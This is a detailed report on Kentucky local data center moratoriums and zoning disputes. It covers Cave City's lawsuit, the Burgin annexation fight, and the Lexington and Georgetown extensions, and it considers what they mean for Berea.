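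The council had started to close this gap in March, when it voted 6 to 0 on first reading for an amendment making data centers a conditional use. In April it set that amendment aside at Myatt's request. The commission then approved a different version, requested by Mayor Dwayne Hatcher. This version made data centers a permitted use, but only in the heavy industrial district (I-2), which covers about 14 percent of the city. A developer would have had to meet five conditions, such as generating at least half of the site's electricity and keeping buildings 1,000 feet from residential districts.

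Hatcher told the commission that he didn't want to "close the window of opportunity". Myatt preferred written standards because a board of adjustment, which decides on conditional uses, might act arbitrarily and draw the city into litigation. Council member Leticia Cline disagreed, telling WKU Public Radio that "by no means should any data center ever be a permitted use property".

After weeks of rumors about a project, a standing-room crowd came to the council meeting on May 11. City attorney Bobby Richardson warned that rejecting the amendment would leave the city with no restrictions. The council could not rewrite the amendment itself, and Myatt estimated that sending it back to the commission would take 90 to 120 days. Cline instead proposed a moratorium modeled on a Meade County ordinance. The council rejected the amendment and backed a moratorium, both by 4-1 votes, according to Wilson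 (2026), in *Cave City Council rejects data center zoning ordinance, approves one-year moratorium*. Denny Doyle cast the dissenting vote both times.

The moratorium passed its formal first reading on May 18 and its final vote on May 20, both again by 4-1. Hatcher said he was not for the moratorium but agreed that the city needed more information, Z93 Country (2026) reported.

The ordinance stops the city from accepting, reviewing, processing or approving applications for data centers for 12 months, unless the council ends the pause early or extends it. It excludes computer rooms that only support another business. The planning commission must study infrastructure, environmental effects and suitable districts, then propose rules to the council. *Cave City council presses pause button on data center developments* (Wilson, 2026) also describes a severability clause, which would keep the rest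 of the ordinance in force if a court struck down one part.

### The application

Kentucky Industrial Alliance, a company owned by three local landowners, had bought most of the site in December 2024. According to its *Verified Complaint and Petition for Declaratory Judgment* (2026), the company submitted a development plan to the planning commission on May 11, before the council met that evening. Myatt acknowledged the application in a letter dated May 13.

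City officials nevertheless said they knew of no applicant. Richardson said so on May 14 and added that he knew of "no potential litigation", according to *Data center moratorium proposal heads to Cave City council vote* (Wilson, 2026). Hatcher gave residents a similar answer after the final vote on May 20. The public first learned of a specific proposal from the lawsuit on June 8.

The date of the application is uncertain. A copy that surfaced in June gives May 18 as the submission date, but the owner's certification was signed on May 11, according to WNKY's *Development application details show Cave City project entered formal review process*. Both dates fall before the final vote, but the council had already publicly backed a moratorium by May 18, so the later date would make it harder for the company to say that it had no warning.

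A draft economic analysis that became public with the application describes the 1,200 MW campus as 10 buildings on roughly 600 acres, partly in the city and partly in unincorporated Barren County. The campus would have about 360 direct jobs and get its power from on-site gas generators and East Kentucky Power Cooperative. *Development application raises new questions in Cave City data center debate* (Wilson, 2026) notes that the draft calls these figures planning-grade estimates. The cooperative and its local member, Farmers RECC, said in June that they had received no applications for data center projects.

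The draft puts water use at about 300,000 gallons a day with closed-loop cooling, roughly 2 percent of what a campus this size would need if it used only evaporative cooling. Cline had worried that data centers would take up most of the city. The full 600 acres would equal less than a quarter of the city's area, and some of that land is outside city limits.

Officials and the company also disagree about secrecy. KLC says the company's talks with city leaders took place under a complete nondisclosure agreement. In *Kentucky Industrial Alliance issues data center statement* (2026), published by Glasgow News 1, the company denies that any local official has such an agreement with it.

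### What the company claims and how the city answers

The company's first claim is that the moratorium was in effect a text amendment, so the council had to refer it to the planning commission, which then had to give public notice and hold a hearing. Neither happened, and the council went from Cline's motion to the final vote in nine days.

The company also calls the moratorium arbitrary. It says the council made no clear findings about why the city needed a pause, did not link the one-year length to any planning work, and had just rejected a set of reasonable regulations. The ordinance weakens part of this claim because it directs the planning commission to study data centers and draft rules. The council also formed a three-member committee on the project in June, but that was after the company had sued. And the council did have a finished set of rules in front of it on May 11, as the complaint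 says.

Finally, the company says it has a vested right, meaning a right to have its project judged under the rules that applied before the city changed them. It wants the court to strike down the moratorium or, failing that, to order the commission to hear its plan under the rules in force before May 20.

The city moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the company never filed a valid development plan. Its lawyers say the company submitted a two-page application form on May 11 without the plan, engineering drawings or other supporting material. They conclude that the moratorium did not stop the city from considering anything, so the company has suffered no legal injury. The planning commission agrees that it received an application but says no plan came with it, according to Glasgow News 1's *Cave City moves to toss lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).

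If the judge accepts the city's argument that the company had no injury, he could end the case without deciding whether a Kentucky council can pass a moratorium without its planning commission. KLC wants cities to keep the discretion to pause unforeseen land uses, and it is helping to pay for Cave City's defense because it considers the case important statewide.

### Where the power to pause comes from

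No section heading in Chapter 100 of the *Kentucky Revised Statutes*, the planning and zoning law, mentions moratoriums. A city therefore has to find the power to impose one in a more general law. The two main candidates are interim zoning and home rule.

KRS 100.201 (text on FindLaw) provides for 12 months of interim zoning in places that are still finishing a comprehensive plan. Many Kentucky moratoriums also last a year, but the section is a poor fit for most of them because a city with permanent zoning has normally finished its plan. The section also could not support the two-year moratoriums in Allen, Bell and Rowan counties.

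Even a city that qualified for interim zoning could not use it to act quickly. KRS 100.328 requires the same procedure for interim regulations as for permanent ones (FindLaw's *Bylaws and procedures*). *Ky. Rev. Stat. § 100.207* requires a text from the planning commission and at least one public hearing. Interim zoning would therefore not make valid an ordinance that a council had passed in nine days without its commission.

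Home rule is a better basis. KRS 82.082 allows a Kentucky city to exercise any power within its boundaries that serves a public purpose and does not conflict with the constitution or a statute. A city's action conflicts with a statute if the statute expressly prohibits it, or if the legislature has enacted a comprehensive scheme on the same general subject. Cave City could argue that nothing in Chapter 100 prohibits a short pause. The company could reply that Chapter 100 is such a scheme, so a city can restrict land use only by following it.

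Both sides would then have to argue about what a moratorium is. The procedure for a text amendment is clear. Under the 2018 text of KRS 100.211 on Justia, the planning commission must hold a hearing and make a recommendation before adoption, even if the council proposed the change.

A moratorium resembles an amendment because, for a year, it changes what an owner can get permission to build. But it doesn't change the wording of the zoning ordinance, and it expires on its own. Treating every moratorium as an amendment would also require a hearing and up to 60 days of review, during which developers could apply under the rules the city was trying to replace.

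Courts in other states, whose decisions do not bind Kentucky judges, have disagreed about whether local governments have this power. Minnesota's highest court upheld a temporary building moratorium in *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), ruling that a town may adopt one if it acts in good faith and uses the time to plan. Pennsylvania's highest court struck one down in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) because the state's planning law did not authorize moratoriums.

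In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a temporary moratorium does not automatically count as a taking of property for which the government must pay. The court added that a pause of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. The ruling gives a one-year moratorium some protection against federal claims for compensation, but a city must still follow state procedure.

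If the council made a procedural mistake, the judge would still have to decide its legal effect. The company says it makes the moratorium void from the start. The answer may depend on how serious the mistake was, because a separate section of Chapter 100, KRS 100.182, covers the effect of failing to comply strictly with procedural and publication requirements.

### Whether an earlier application keeps the old rules

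States differ on when a developer's rights vest. In many, the owner must hold a valid permit and have spent substantial money relying on it. A few protect a project from the day the owner files a complete application. Kentucky Industrial Alliance had no permit, so its claim would probably fail under the first rule. Under the second, the case would depend on whether a two-page form was a complete application.

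Kentucky Industrial Alliance argues that it has a vested interest because it took on substantial liability, citing *Perkins v. Joint City-County Planning Commission*, a 1972 Kentucky decision. The company lists $2 million for extra land and $2,655 in filing fees.

The $2 million is weaker evidence than it first appears. It paid for 75.8 acres outside the city limits, where Cave City's zoning did not apply, and the company still owns the land and could use or sell it. The company says, however, that it needed the land to complete an option agreement with a data center developer.

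Myatt, the planning director, said on April 30 that the ordinance allowed data centers, which helps the company's case. But the council had been considering restrictions since March, and the company applied on the day of a scheduled vote on them, which helps the city. A judge who asks whether the company relied on the old rules in good faith would have to weigh both Myatt's statement and the timing of the application.

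A recent Nashville case shows how hard it can be for a developer to win early in a lawsuit. In October 2026 a federal judge dismissed all nine claims that DC BLOX had brought over the city's moratorium, although the company had spent roughly $23 million on land. The judge could not tell what property interest DC BLOX was asserting but allowed it to revise three of the claims, according to NewsChannel 5's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center*.

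Missouri courts have both granted and denied preliminary injunctions, which temporarily block a measure while a case continues. On November 9, a judge denied one against Springfield's moratorium because the developer had not shown irreparable harm. The month before, plaintiffs in a related suit won an injunction against Benton County over its moratorium (KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026)).

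### The annexation lawsuit

Kentucky Industrial Alliance filed a second lawsuit on June 30, seeking to void Cave City's 2024 annexation of about 245 acres of the site. The city had used a procedure that requires written consent from every owner. The company says the entire annexation is invalid because the family that consented did not own a cemetery of about 0.09 acres inside the tract (Wilson, *Second lawsuit seeks to void Cave City annexation*, 2026).

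The cemetery makes up less than 0.05 percent of the 245 annexed acres, but if the annexation fails, all of that land would lie outside the city and the moratorium would not apply to it. Barren County has no countywide zoning, so no local zoning rule would replace the moratorium. The company would also lose the I-2 zoning it says it relied on, but it would not need that zoning outside the city.

Richardson, the city attorney, had represented the company in 2025 when it asked the county for permission to move the graves. He has defended his conduct and said his advice followed the law. The city hired an outside firm with zoning experience to defend it against the company's lawsuits.

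On August 24 the parties agreed to combine the two cases and deal with the annexation first. Judge John T. Alexander said his decision would not be "a referendum" on data centers, according to *Industrial Alliance lawsuits against Cave City consolidated* (Brown, 2026). He scheduled another court date for November 23 but said it would not be a major hearing. Searches found no ruling in either case.

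Delay favors the city because the moratorium remains in force and the planning commission has said it will take no further action on the application until the litigation ends. Unless extended, the moratorium will expire in May 2027, possibly before the judge considers the company's objections to it. The vested-rights claim would still matter after that if the city had adopted stricter permanent rules.

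### Murray's one-week moratorium

Murray, whose mayor, Bob Rogers, had feared legal repercussions, passed its one-week moratorium on June 11, three days after the suit against Cave City. The planning commission planned to take up the city's draft rules again on June 23. The rules followed the Kentucky Resources Council's model. But Rogers wanted the commission to approve them on June 16 so that the city council could hold a first reading on June 18, WKMS reported.

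Such a short pause is easier to defend against the charge that its length is arbitrary, because every day of it has a purpose. It does less to answer the procedural claim. If a moratorium is a text amendment, the council needs a hearing whether the pause lasts a week or a year. Murray's timetable was also very tight, because the moratorium would end at about the time of the first reading and the new rules could not take effect until the council had voted again.

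Murray also faced less legal risk than Cave City. A developer would have had little reason to sue over a single week and no pending application on which to base a claim.

### The November election

Clifton Parsley, one of the four council members who voted for Cave City's moratorium, ran for mayor against Hatcher and made that vote central to his campaign. A company called Community Growth Action spent $1,637 on mailed ads for Hatcher, according to WKMS's *Here are six Kentucky counties where data centers could factor*. The company was not registered with the state's election finance agency.

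Parsley won by a wide margin on November 3. WVXU's *Data centers loomed large in local elections* reported that Doyle, the only council member to vote against the moratorium, lost his seat by finishing outside the top six candidates. The election makes the city less likely to drop the moratorium or settle on terms that favor the project. It also removes the mayor who had asked for data centers to be a permitted use. The judge still has to decide the case on the law.

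### How Berea's position differs

The most important difference from Cave City would be that Berea had no pending application when its council voted, although no one has publicly confirmed this. If it had none, a company that applied later could not claim that Berea had changed the rules after it applied. A landowner who had already spent money on a project might still try to sue, but would have a weaker case than Kentucky Industrial Alliance has.

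The procedural claim does not depend on an earlier application in the same way. A developer that Berea turned away during the year could argue that the council should have sent the moratorium to its planning commission first. It is unclear whether the council did. A hearing and a recommendation before the vote would answer most of this objection. Berea had taken its manufactured-homes amendment through both steps a few months earlier.

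Berea also needs to know whether its zoning ordinance allows uses it does not list. Under Myatt's reading of Cave City's ordinance, the city had no restrictions on data centers once the council rejected the amendment. If Berea officials read their ordinance the same way, a court order against the moratorium could allow data centers in some districts until the council passed new rules. If the ordinance prohibits unlisted uses, the city would have some protection even without the moratorium.

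## Mercer County and Burgin: a moratorium that stops at the city limits

Mercer County's fiscal court unanimously passed a one-year moratorium on August 11, 2026, but it covers only unincorporated land. Burgin, a city of about 1,000 people in the same county, had no zoning and was considering annexing the farmland where the developer Panattoni wants to build a hyperscale data center. If Burgin annexed the land, neither the moratorium nor any local zoning law would apply to the site, WVXU reported.

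### The proposal and its supporters

Panattoni's "Project Bluegrass" would cover 950 acres north of Burgin. The site is about a mile from Shaker Village of Pleasant Hill, a National Historic Landmark where a nonprofit preserves 34 buildings of a 19th-century religious community, according to WKMS's *Shakers settled in KY in the 19th century* (2026). The county also has a coal-fired power station, E.W. Brown. *A county's data center moratorium doesn't include a small city* (Niemeyer, 2026) reports that, according to the local utility, the developer proposes to build in phases up to 1,300 MW, slightly more than the Cave City project.

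Some of the strongest local support for the data center came from Burgin's school district, which has just over 500 students. Opponents obtained messages in which school officials expected it to bring the district $25 million to $30 million a year in taxes. That would be roughly $50,000 to $60,000 per student. The city's entire budget for the year starting in July 2026 was $1.75 million, according to Moore in *Burgin City Council Approves $1.7 Budget; Tables Annexation Vote*.

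The school officials' figure is not an independent estimate. Ben Bradshaw, a board member who circulated material supporting the project, works for the utility that would supply its power. He told colleagues he was writing as a board member and a resident.

### What annexation would have changed

While the site remains unincorporated, the fiscal court decides its zoning. If Burgin annexed the site, that power would pass to the city council, which had no zoning ordinance it could use to refuse a project or set conditions on it. The city would also have to provide services such as water, sewer, police and fire protection.

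State law normally prevents such a gap. Under KRS 100.209, a city with zoning can set the rules for land before annexing it, and if it doesn't, the land keeps its old restrictions until the city changes them. But the section is written for cities that have adopted zoning, and Burgin had not.

### The July vote

Burgin's council took up the annexation on July 9, at a special meeting that did not allow public comment. The ordinance would have added more than 1,000 acres and roughly doubled the city's size. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Burgin, Kentucky* lists four earlier annexations, filed between 2005 and 2008, that total about 88 acres.

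Council member Sindicat Dunn tried and failed to attach a data center moratorium to the annexation ordinance. The moratorium would have lasted until the city reached an agreement with the county's planning commission. Scott McCoy, who supported annexation, said the city could instead negotiate a "developer's agreement" covering water, light and noise. Melinda Wofford replied that the council had too little information to trust the developer and no regulations to rely on. The council voted 3-2 to advance the ordinance, with Dunn and Wofford opposed, according to WKYU's *City council in Mercer County advances annexation* (2026).

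A developer's agreement is a contract, so Burgin could get only the terms that Panattoni accepted. The city's best leverage was annexation, which it would give up if the council annexed the land before signing an agreement. The city would then have no zoning to fall back on.

The council scheduled the second reading for July 20, only 11 days later. Harrodsburg, the county seat, objected. Its attorney, Norrie Currens, said Burgin had not given the 14 days' notice that state law requires when another city's utility has a water line on the land. Harrodsburg also supplies Burgin's water, and Currens said nobody had talked with Harrodsburg about how to serve the site.

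Burgin then canceled the July 20 meeting. The city said the July 9 meeting had not been legally accurate because the ordinance had not yet had a first reading (Niemeyer, 2026, *A Mercer County city wants to annex land*). The 3-2 vote therefore had no legal effect, but the council could start again.

### Protests and a second attempt

Joe Monroe became interim mayor in July after the previous mayor resigned. By the council's August 11 meeting, Panattoni had submitted a new annexation petition but asked Monroe to leave it off the agenda. More than a dozen residents spoke against the project anyway. One of them, Robin Dean, said Burgin risked becoming "a pawn in a game of jurisdictional convenience". Other opponents worried about water, noise, farmland and whether the local fire service could protect such a large site.

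Billy Rankin, the chief executive of Shaker Village, said noise and construction would spoil a place that people visit for its quiet. He also criticized the developer for trying to get around county zoning before telling the public much about the project.

In a slideshow for council members, Panattoni said the data center would not harm the surrounding land, water or electric utilities. At a meeting on September 8, Brock Tomlinson, a senior vice president, said it could bring tens of millions of dollars in local tax revenue and agreed with Governor Beshear that residents should not pay its costs.

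Monroe said he was neutral until the company proved its case. He had not seen a plan, and he said the company would prepare final drawings only after annexation. The council would therefore have had to give up the county's protections before it knew what it was approving.

At the September 8 meeting, Monroe broke a tie to advance an ordinance that would have Burgin join the county's joint planning commission. The council was then due to vote on whether its attorney should draft a new annexation ordinance. One member was absent, and another, Travis Irvine, had recused himself because he worked for the school district. Wofford walked out, leaving too few members to hold the vote, according to *Burgin city council member walks out to stop a vote* (Niemeyer, 2026).

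In October, Monroe broke another tie, and the city voted to rejoin the commission. LEX News' *Burgin City Council votes to rejoin joint planning commission* reports that the council also decided not to consider any annexation until Burgin was a member. Membership gives Burgin a way to adopt zoning but does not by itself restrict data centers. Monroe said zoning would make the project harder but would not stop it.

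### The county's rejected ordinance

While Burgin debated annexation, the county was writing permanent rules. The planning commission heard a first draft on April 28 and unanimously recommended a third draft on July 30, although about 200 opponents attended its meetings, WPLN reported. The final draft created an Industrial Technology (I-T) zone for data centers in unincorporated areas and Harrodsburg. Data centers would be a permitted use there, but a developer would first have to get its land rezoned. The table shows the main terms of the draft, which Mercer County published.

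| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Location in unincorporated areas | All main buildings within 1.5 miles of the power station's entrance |
| Farmland | No rezoning of land in the A-1 district, which represents prime farmland |
| Size | At least 300 acres per campus and no more than 1,500 acres in total |
| Setbacks | 750 feet from homes, 500 feet from public streets, 250 feet from agricultural districts |
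| Noise at the campus boundary | 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, with exceptions such as generator tests |
| Water | A signed agreement before land clearing, with the developer paying for all the water and sewer capacity it needs |
| Inspection fund | $50 million in escrow, with the interest paying for an engineer, inspectors and any penalties |
| Removal of the site | $100 million in escrow, or another approved amount equal to 150 percent of the estimated cost |
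| Violations | $20,000 a day |

Data centers inside Burgin would have counted toward the 1,500-acre limit. The county could not stop Burgin from accepting the 950-acre project, but it could have limited all other sites to a combined 550 acres.

The noise rules were stricter than the table shows. They also prohibited any increase over existing sound levels at the nearest homes, so a data center in quiet countryside could meet the 55-decibel limit and still violate the rules.

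Even these terms did not satisfy opponents. Rankin said the ordinance would have allowed a data center within 2,000 feet of Shaker Village's border. He wanted the county to study its land, natural resources and tourism before deciding where data centers could go. Henry Graddy, a lawyer for the opposition group We Are Mercer County, had made a similar objection to the first draft in April, telling officials they were "attempting to zone without planning", the Harrodsburg Herald reported.

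The fiscal court held the first reading of the ordinance on September 8 and voted it down on September 28. *Mercer County fiscal court rejects data center zoning ordinance* (Hogsten) reports that the ordinance will not go back to the planning commission. *Mercer County officials reject regulations to allow data centers* (Niemeyer, 2026) reports that no developer had proposed a project for the land officials were considering rezoning.

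The rejection kept the moratorium in place but did not ban data centers permanently. Niemeyer had described the moratorium as a pause until the court could pass the new rules, so approving them might have ended it after seven weeks. Unless the court extends it or adopts other rules, the moratorium will expire in August 2027, and the county will have to judge any application under its existing zoning.

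### The election in Burgin

George Hensley, a council member who supported annexation, was the only candidate for mayor on the November ballot. Monroe, who had missed the filing deadline, won as a write-in candidate with 273 votes, or 75 percent. Community Growth Action, the group that had backed Cave City's incumbent mayor, paid for mailers supporting Hensley.

Wofford received the most votes for council. Four other opponents of annexation won seats, including Beth Corea, an organizer of the protests. Irvine took the sixth seat. The two annexation supporters who sought reelection finished last among 11 candidates, WVXU reported.

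Opponents hold five of the six seats on the next council, so it is unlikely to annex the site. The land remains unincorporated, so the county moratorium still applies to it. Panattoni could wait for the moratorium to end and apply to the county, or ask a later Burgin council for annexation. Zoning in Burgin would protect the city even if its officials came to support annexation, because the project would still have to meet written rules.

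### Winchester's moratorium

Winchester, the seat of Clark County, has the opposite gap. Its commissioners passed a one-year moratorium on September 1, 2026, but it applies only inside the city. LEX News reported that Adam Johnson, a resident, called it a great first step but said most of the land was outside Winchester. Another speaker, Robin Kunkel, asked the Clark County Fiscal Court to pass its own moratorium.

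Winchester had no zone or regulations for data centers, and the planning commission's attorney had warned that this would put any application in "troubling legal waters". Planning director Rob Jeffries also worried that if neighboring governments all had moratoriums and Winchester did not, developers would see the city as a great place to build, according to WinCity Voices' *Winchester pauses data centers amid zoning concerns*.

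Winchester's moratorium gives the city time to write rules, but it likewise cannot keep a data center out of the rest of Clark County. A developer who cannot apply in Winchester can look for land just outside the city, where a large campus would probably fit more easily.

### Land around Berea

Berea's moratorium has the same kind of gap as Winchester's. In September, WinCity Voices listed Madison County among neighbors with moratoriums but gave no date or terms. Searches did not find the measure itself. If the county does have a moratorium, Berea would need to know when it ends, because a county moratorium that expired before November 2027 would reopen land outside the city to data centers while Berea's own was still in force.

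Annexation is less likely to create a loophole in Berea than in Burgin because Berea has zoning. If the moratorium covers newly annexed land, a developer would have little reason to seek annexation while it lasts. But a landowner might seek annexation later if Berea's permanent rules are looser than the county's.

An annexation can also move faster than a zoning rule. Burgin's council scheduled two annexation readings 11 days apart, while Mercer County spent five months on an ordinance that failed. Berea's council could decide, as Burgin's eventually did, not to consider annexations until it has rules for the land. It could also limit that pause to sites proposed for data centers.

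Berea may have some influence over sites it does not zone, because its water plant also supplies the Southern Madison Water District. Harrodsburg is in a similar position with Burgin. Mercer County's draft would have given the water supplier a seat on the committee negotiating each data center's water agreement and required the developer to pay for any expansion. Berea could seek similar terms in its contract with the water district. Those terms could stop a data center from using Berea's reservoirs without the city's agreement, but they would not keep out a data center that had another source of water.

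## Lexington and Georgetown: moratoriums that were extended

Lexington and Georgetown, two larger cities north of Berea, each paused data centers for a few months in 2026 and then extended the pause before permanent rules were ready. Lexington's moratorium will now last almost 17 months, about three and a half times as long as the council first planned. Georgetown has changed the end date of its moratorium twice.

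### The sale that prompted Lexington's vote

On May 27, 2026, DartPoints, a Dallas data center operator, announced that it had bought a former Lexmark campus on New Circle Road. It paid $29 million (Czar, *Lexmark data center sold to Dallas-based company*, 2026). The 29.5-acre site has its own electrical substation and about 81,000 square feet of existing data center space. DartPoints (2026) planned a first phase of 20 to 30 MW, with room to grow to 70 MW, and hoped to serve hyperscale companies among other customers.

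The site already had the zoning it needed, so the sale did not come before the council. Council member Emma Curtis said residents had made clear they did not want the expansion, "so we acted", according to lexingtonky.news' *Kentucky's two largest cities take action to address concerns*.

On June 9 the council suspended its rules so that it could introduce and pass a moratorium on the same day. The vote was unanimous. lexingtonky.news' *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County* lists what the city stopped doing until October 31:

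- accepting and processing rezoning applications that show a data center as the proposed use
- accepting and reviewing development plans for data centers
- issuing any permit or approval that a data center needs in order to operate

The halt on permits mattered most to DartPoints, which needed no rezoning and so would not have been affected by a pause on rezonings alone. The company had not yet asked the city for any permits, according to LEX 18's *Lexington City Council unanimously passes a moratorium on new data center approvals*.

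In a companion resolution, the council told the planning commission to write data center rules. Liz Sheehan, the council member who introduced both measures, expected a commission hearing in late July and a return to the council in August. According to WEKU's *Lexington enacts moratorium on data center development* (2026), she said the city had already planned to finish by October, so the moratorium sped up the work only slightly.

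### What the draft rules would allow

Consultants working on a plan for Lexington's Blue Sky industrial district had already drafted data center rules for the whole county. They presented a version on May 21, before DartPoints announced its purchase. According to lexingtonky.news' *As data centers move into Kentucky*, that version included a 1,000-foot buffer around farmland outside the city's growth boundary, because noise could affect horse operations.

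The City of Lexington published its first full draft in June. LEX 18's *Lexington planners recommend approval of new data center zoning rules* describes how it treated each type of facility:

- **Major data centers**, larger than 50,000 square feet, would be prohibited in every zone.
- **Minor data centers**, up to that size, would be a conditional use in the wholesale and warehouse (B-4) and light industrial (I-1) zones.
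- **Server rooms** that support another business would need no special approval in certain office zones. They could take up 10 percent of the main use's floor area or 2,500 square feet, whichever was greater.

The consultants had considered the heavy industrial zone, where Bowling Green permits data centers, but found that little of it in Fayette County was far enough from homes. Lexington's size limit was much stricter than the one in a draft that Louisville planners released on June 9, which would ban only data centers larger than 500,000 square feet.

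Lexington's planning commission tightened the draft after about three hours of public comment on July 30. *Lexington planners add more restrictions for data centers* (Snyder, 2026) lists the changes.

| Subject | June draft | After the July 30 hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data center allowed | 50,000 square feet | 40,000 square feet |
| Electricity | A plan for energy use, but no fixed cap | 25 MW cap |
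| Distance from homes, schools and health care | 1,000 feet | 1,500 feet |
| Noise | A plan for controlling it | 30 decibels over 24 hours |
| Cooling | A plan for saving water | No evaporative cooling |

The 25 MW cap closed a gap in the June draft, under which a data center small enough to count as minor could have used far more electricity than its floor area would suggest. DartPoints advertised space for server racks drawing up to 200 kilowatts each. At that density, 125 racks would draw 25 MW and could fit in less than a tenth of a 40,000-square-foot building, not counting the cooling and electrical equipment.

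The 30-decibel noise limit looks less carefully chosen. That is about as loud as a whisper, and ordinary traffic makes most of a city louder. Mercer County's rejected ordinance would have allowed 55 decibels at night. Over open ground, a sound that measures 55 decibels at 500 feet would fall to 30 only at about 1.7 miles. Depending on where and how the city measured noise, the limit could keep out even the minor data centers that the draft was supposed to allow.

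### Why Lexington missed its first deadline

Planning commissioners blamed the council's schedule, which gave them 60 days to write rules for data centers and, separately, for solar farms. "Don't blame us, blame the council," said Frank Penn, a commissioner. The commission's zoning committee had recommended postponing the data center draft. Curtis disagreed, pointing out that the draft had been public since June 25 and that the commission had already held a work session on it, according to WEKU's *Lexington residents pack public hearing on data centers. What are their concerns?* (2026).

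The dates suggest that the council's calendar was at least as important. The original moratorium lasted 144 days.

| Period in 2026 | Stage | Days |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to July 30 | Planning commission prepares the draft and votes | 51 |
| July 30 to August 18 | Draft waits for the council to return from recess | 19 |
| August 18 to October 6 | Council has the draft but has not held its hearing | 49 |
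| October 6 to October 31 | Time left after the hearing | 25 |

The commission took 51 days to finish its work, and the council held its hearing 68 days later. Some of that time went to reviewing the draft, and the council chose an evening hearing so that more people could attend, according to Smiley Pete's *Civic Connections* (2026). But the late date left only 25 days to address their comments.

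Some residents wanted a complete ban on data centers, and others wanted a two-year moratorium. Forcht Bank and the internet provider Spectrum warned that Lexington's draft rules could apply to their existing technology infrastructure. The University of Kentucky asked that the rules leave room for smaller data centers and suggested its Coldstream research campus as a possible site. LEX 18's *Lexington council sends data center zoning rules back to planning commission* reported that the council returned the draft so the commission could develop a separate zoning category for data centers. A new review could take up to 60 days, so the city could no longer count on having rules by October 31.

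Two days later, on October 8, the council voted 10-1 to suspend its rules again so it could hold the final vote that night, then voted 11-0 to extend the moratorium to October 31, 2027. Sheehan supported the extension but opposed suspending the rules because she wanted more public input, according to LEX 18's *Lexington Urban County Council unanimously extends data center moratorium for one year*. A final vote at the council's October 22 meeting would still have come nine days before the moratorium was due to expire.

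At that meeting the council removed data centers as a main use in six zoning categories, Czar (2026) reported in *Lexington council advances new data center zoning rules, extends moratorium to 2027*. Lexington prohibits any use that a zone's rules do not list as permitted or conditional. A developer therefore could not rely on the old wording to build a data center as a main use in those six zones, even if the moratorium ended before the new rules were ready.

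### What happened to the DartPoints project

The project is on hold, although the council has never voted on it. DartPoints cannot get the permits it needs before November 2027 unless the council ends the moratorium early or makes an exception.

The company has also changed how it describes its plans. In May it advertised expansion to 70 MW. By the July hearing, its lawyer was saying it would only renovate the existing Lexmark facility (Czar, 2026, *Planning Commission recommends tighter restrictions on future data centers in Lexington*). At the October hearing, the company again said it was not a hyperscale data center. Even 70 MW would be below the state energy commission's rough threshold of 100 MW, but it would be nearly three times the cap in Lexington's draft.

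The existing 81,000 square feet of data center space is also about twice the draft's size limit. Kentucky law generally lets an owner continue a lawful existing use after zoning rules change, but not enlarge it. If the final rules resemble the draft, DartPoints might be able to operate in the existing space but not carry out the expansion that prompted the moratorium.

### Georgetown's moratorium and proposed ban

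Georgetown, the seat of Scott County, acted with no data center project under consideration. The moratorium began as a county measure set to run through September 2026. By July, local officials had extended it to the end of December, and Georgetown's council had passed a resolution supporting it, according to LEX 18's *Georgetown, Nicholasville hold meetings on data centers*.

On September 28 the council discussed banning hyperscale data centers in the city. It was sending the proposal to planners and lawyers, but at least one official worried that a ban could affect other businesses, Snyder (2026) reported in *Another Central KY city readies ban on hyperscale data center development*.

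That risk depends on how Georgetown defines "hyperscale". The state energy commission's 100 MW threshold would cover only very large campuses, but the International Data Corporation, a market research firm, sets the minimum at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. A building that size would be a quarter as large as the biggest data center allowed under Lexington's draft. If Georgetown used the firm's definition, its ban could apply to a large employer's own computer center.

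Georgetown's council voted unanimously on October 26 to extend the moratorium to June 30, 2027, to give officials more time to consider restrictions and a possible ban (Czar, 2026, *Another Kentucky city puts pin in data centers*). The city still had no applications from developers. Council member Karen Tingle Sames said Georgetown did not have the resources for a data center, according to LEX 18's *Georgetown extends data center moratorium to June 2027*.

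The extension gives Georgetown nine months from the September discussion to finish its ban. In June, Versailles, in neighboring Woodford County, approved a moratorium that would expire on December 31, according to LEX 18's *Versailles City Council approves data center moratorium through end of year* (2026). The county and its cities enacted bans in September, more than three months before that date. A ban can be quicker to write than rules that allow some data centers, because it needs a sound definition of what is banned but no standards for noise, water and power.

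### Careful work or an undeclared ban

Lexington's extension is defensible because the city used the first few months well. Planners added a power cap that the June draft needed, and businesses and the university raised objections at the October hearing that the council had good reason to consider. The council also changed the old zoning wording instead of relying on the moratorium alone. Adopting the July draft to meet the deadline would have left the city with a noise limit that might not work.

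But a council can extend a moratorium much more easily than it can agree on the rules to replace it. Lexington's council approved the extension two days after its hearing, while the rules went back to the planning commission after four months of work. Members also face little pressure from voters to finish the rules, because many of the residents who spoke wanted no data centers at all, and a moratorium gives them that while it lasts. Curtis had said in July that she would fight for an extension if the rules were not strict enough by October 31, so needing more time was not her only reason for wanting one.

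Lexington's planners have openly proposed prohibiting the largest data centers since May, and Georgetown has said that it is drafting a ban, so "undeclared ban" is still a poor description of how either city has treated them. The term fits smaller data centers in Lexington better. The planning commission's draft would let a developer seek a conditional use permit for a 20 MW data center of 35,000 square feet. The moratorium blocks that application, so it is stricter than the rules it is supposed to lead to.

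Lexington should soon provide better evidence of which explanation is right. If the usual 60-day limit runs from the October 22 vote, the planning commission's new recommendation is due by about December 21, 2026, more than ten months before the moratorium ends. The council would then have ample time to hold a hearing, send the draft back again and still adopt rules. A second extension would be much harder to attribute to a need for more study, and it would add to the legal risk of a pause that already exceeds one year.

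### How Berea could avoid an extension

Berea's one-year moratorium is about two and a half times as long as Lexington's original term, but Lexington already had a consultants' draft when its moratorium began. Berea may have to spend part of its year producing a draft.

Berea should also expect its council to reject the first version. In Lexington, 119 days passed between the June vote and the hearing at which the draft was sent back. If Berea needed two rounds of that length, its planning commission would need a working draft by about March 23, 2027, to finish by the council's November 16 meeting. That would leave only four months for research. The 60-day estimate for each stage would allow a July start, but that would leave no time for a second round.

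The council could shorten the second round by hearing from local businesses, Berea College and the city's utility before the planning commission votes. In Lexington, the bank and the university raised their concerns at the council's hearing, when the draft was already more than three months old. Berea would also need its own limits, because Lexington's 25 MW cap would allow a single data center to use almost twice as much electricity as all of Berea's current customers combined.

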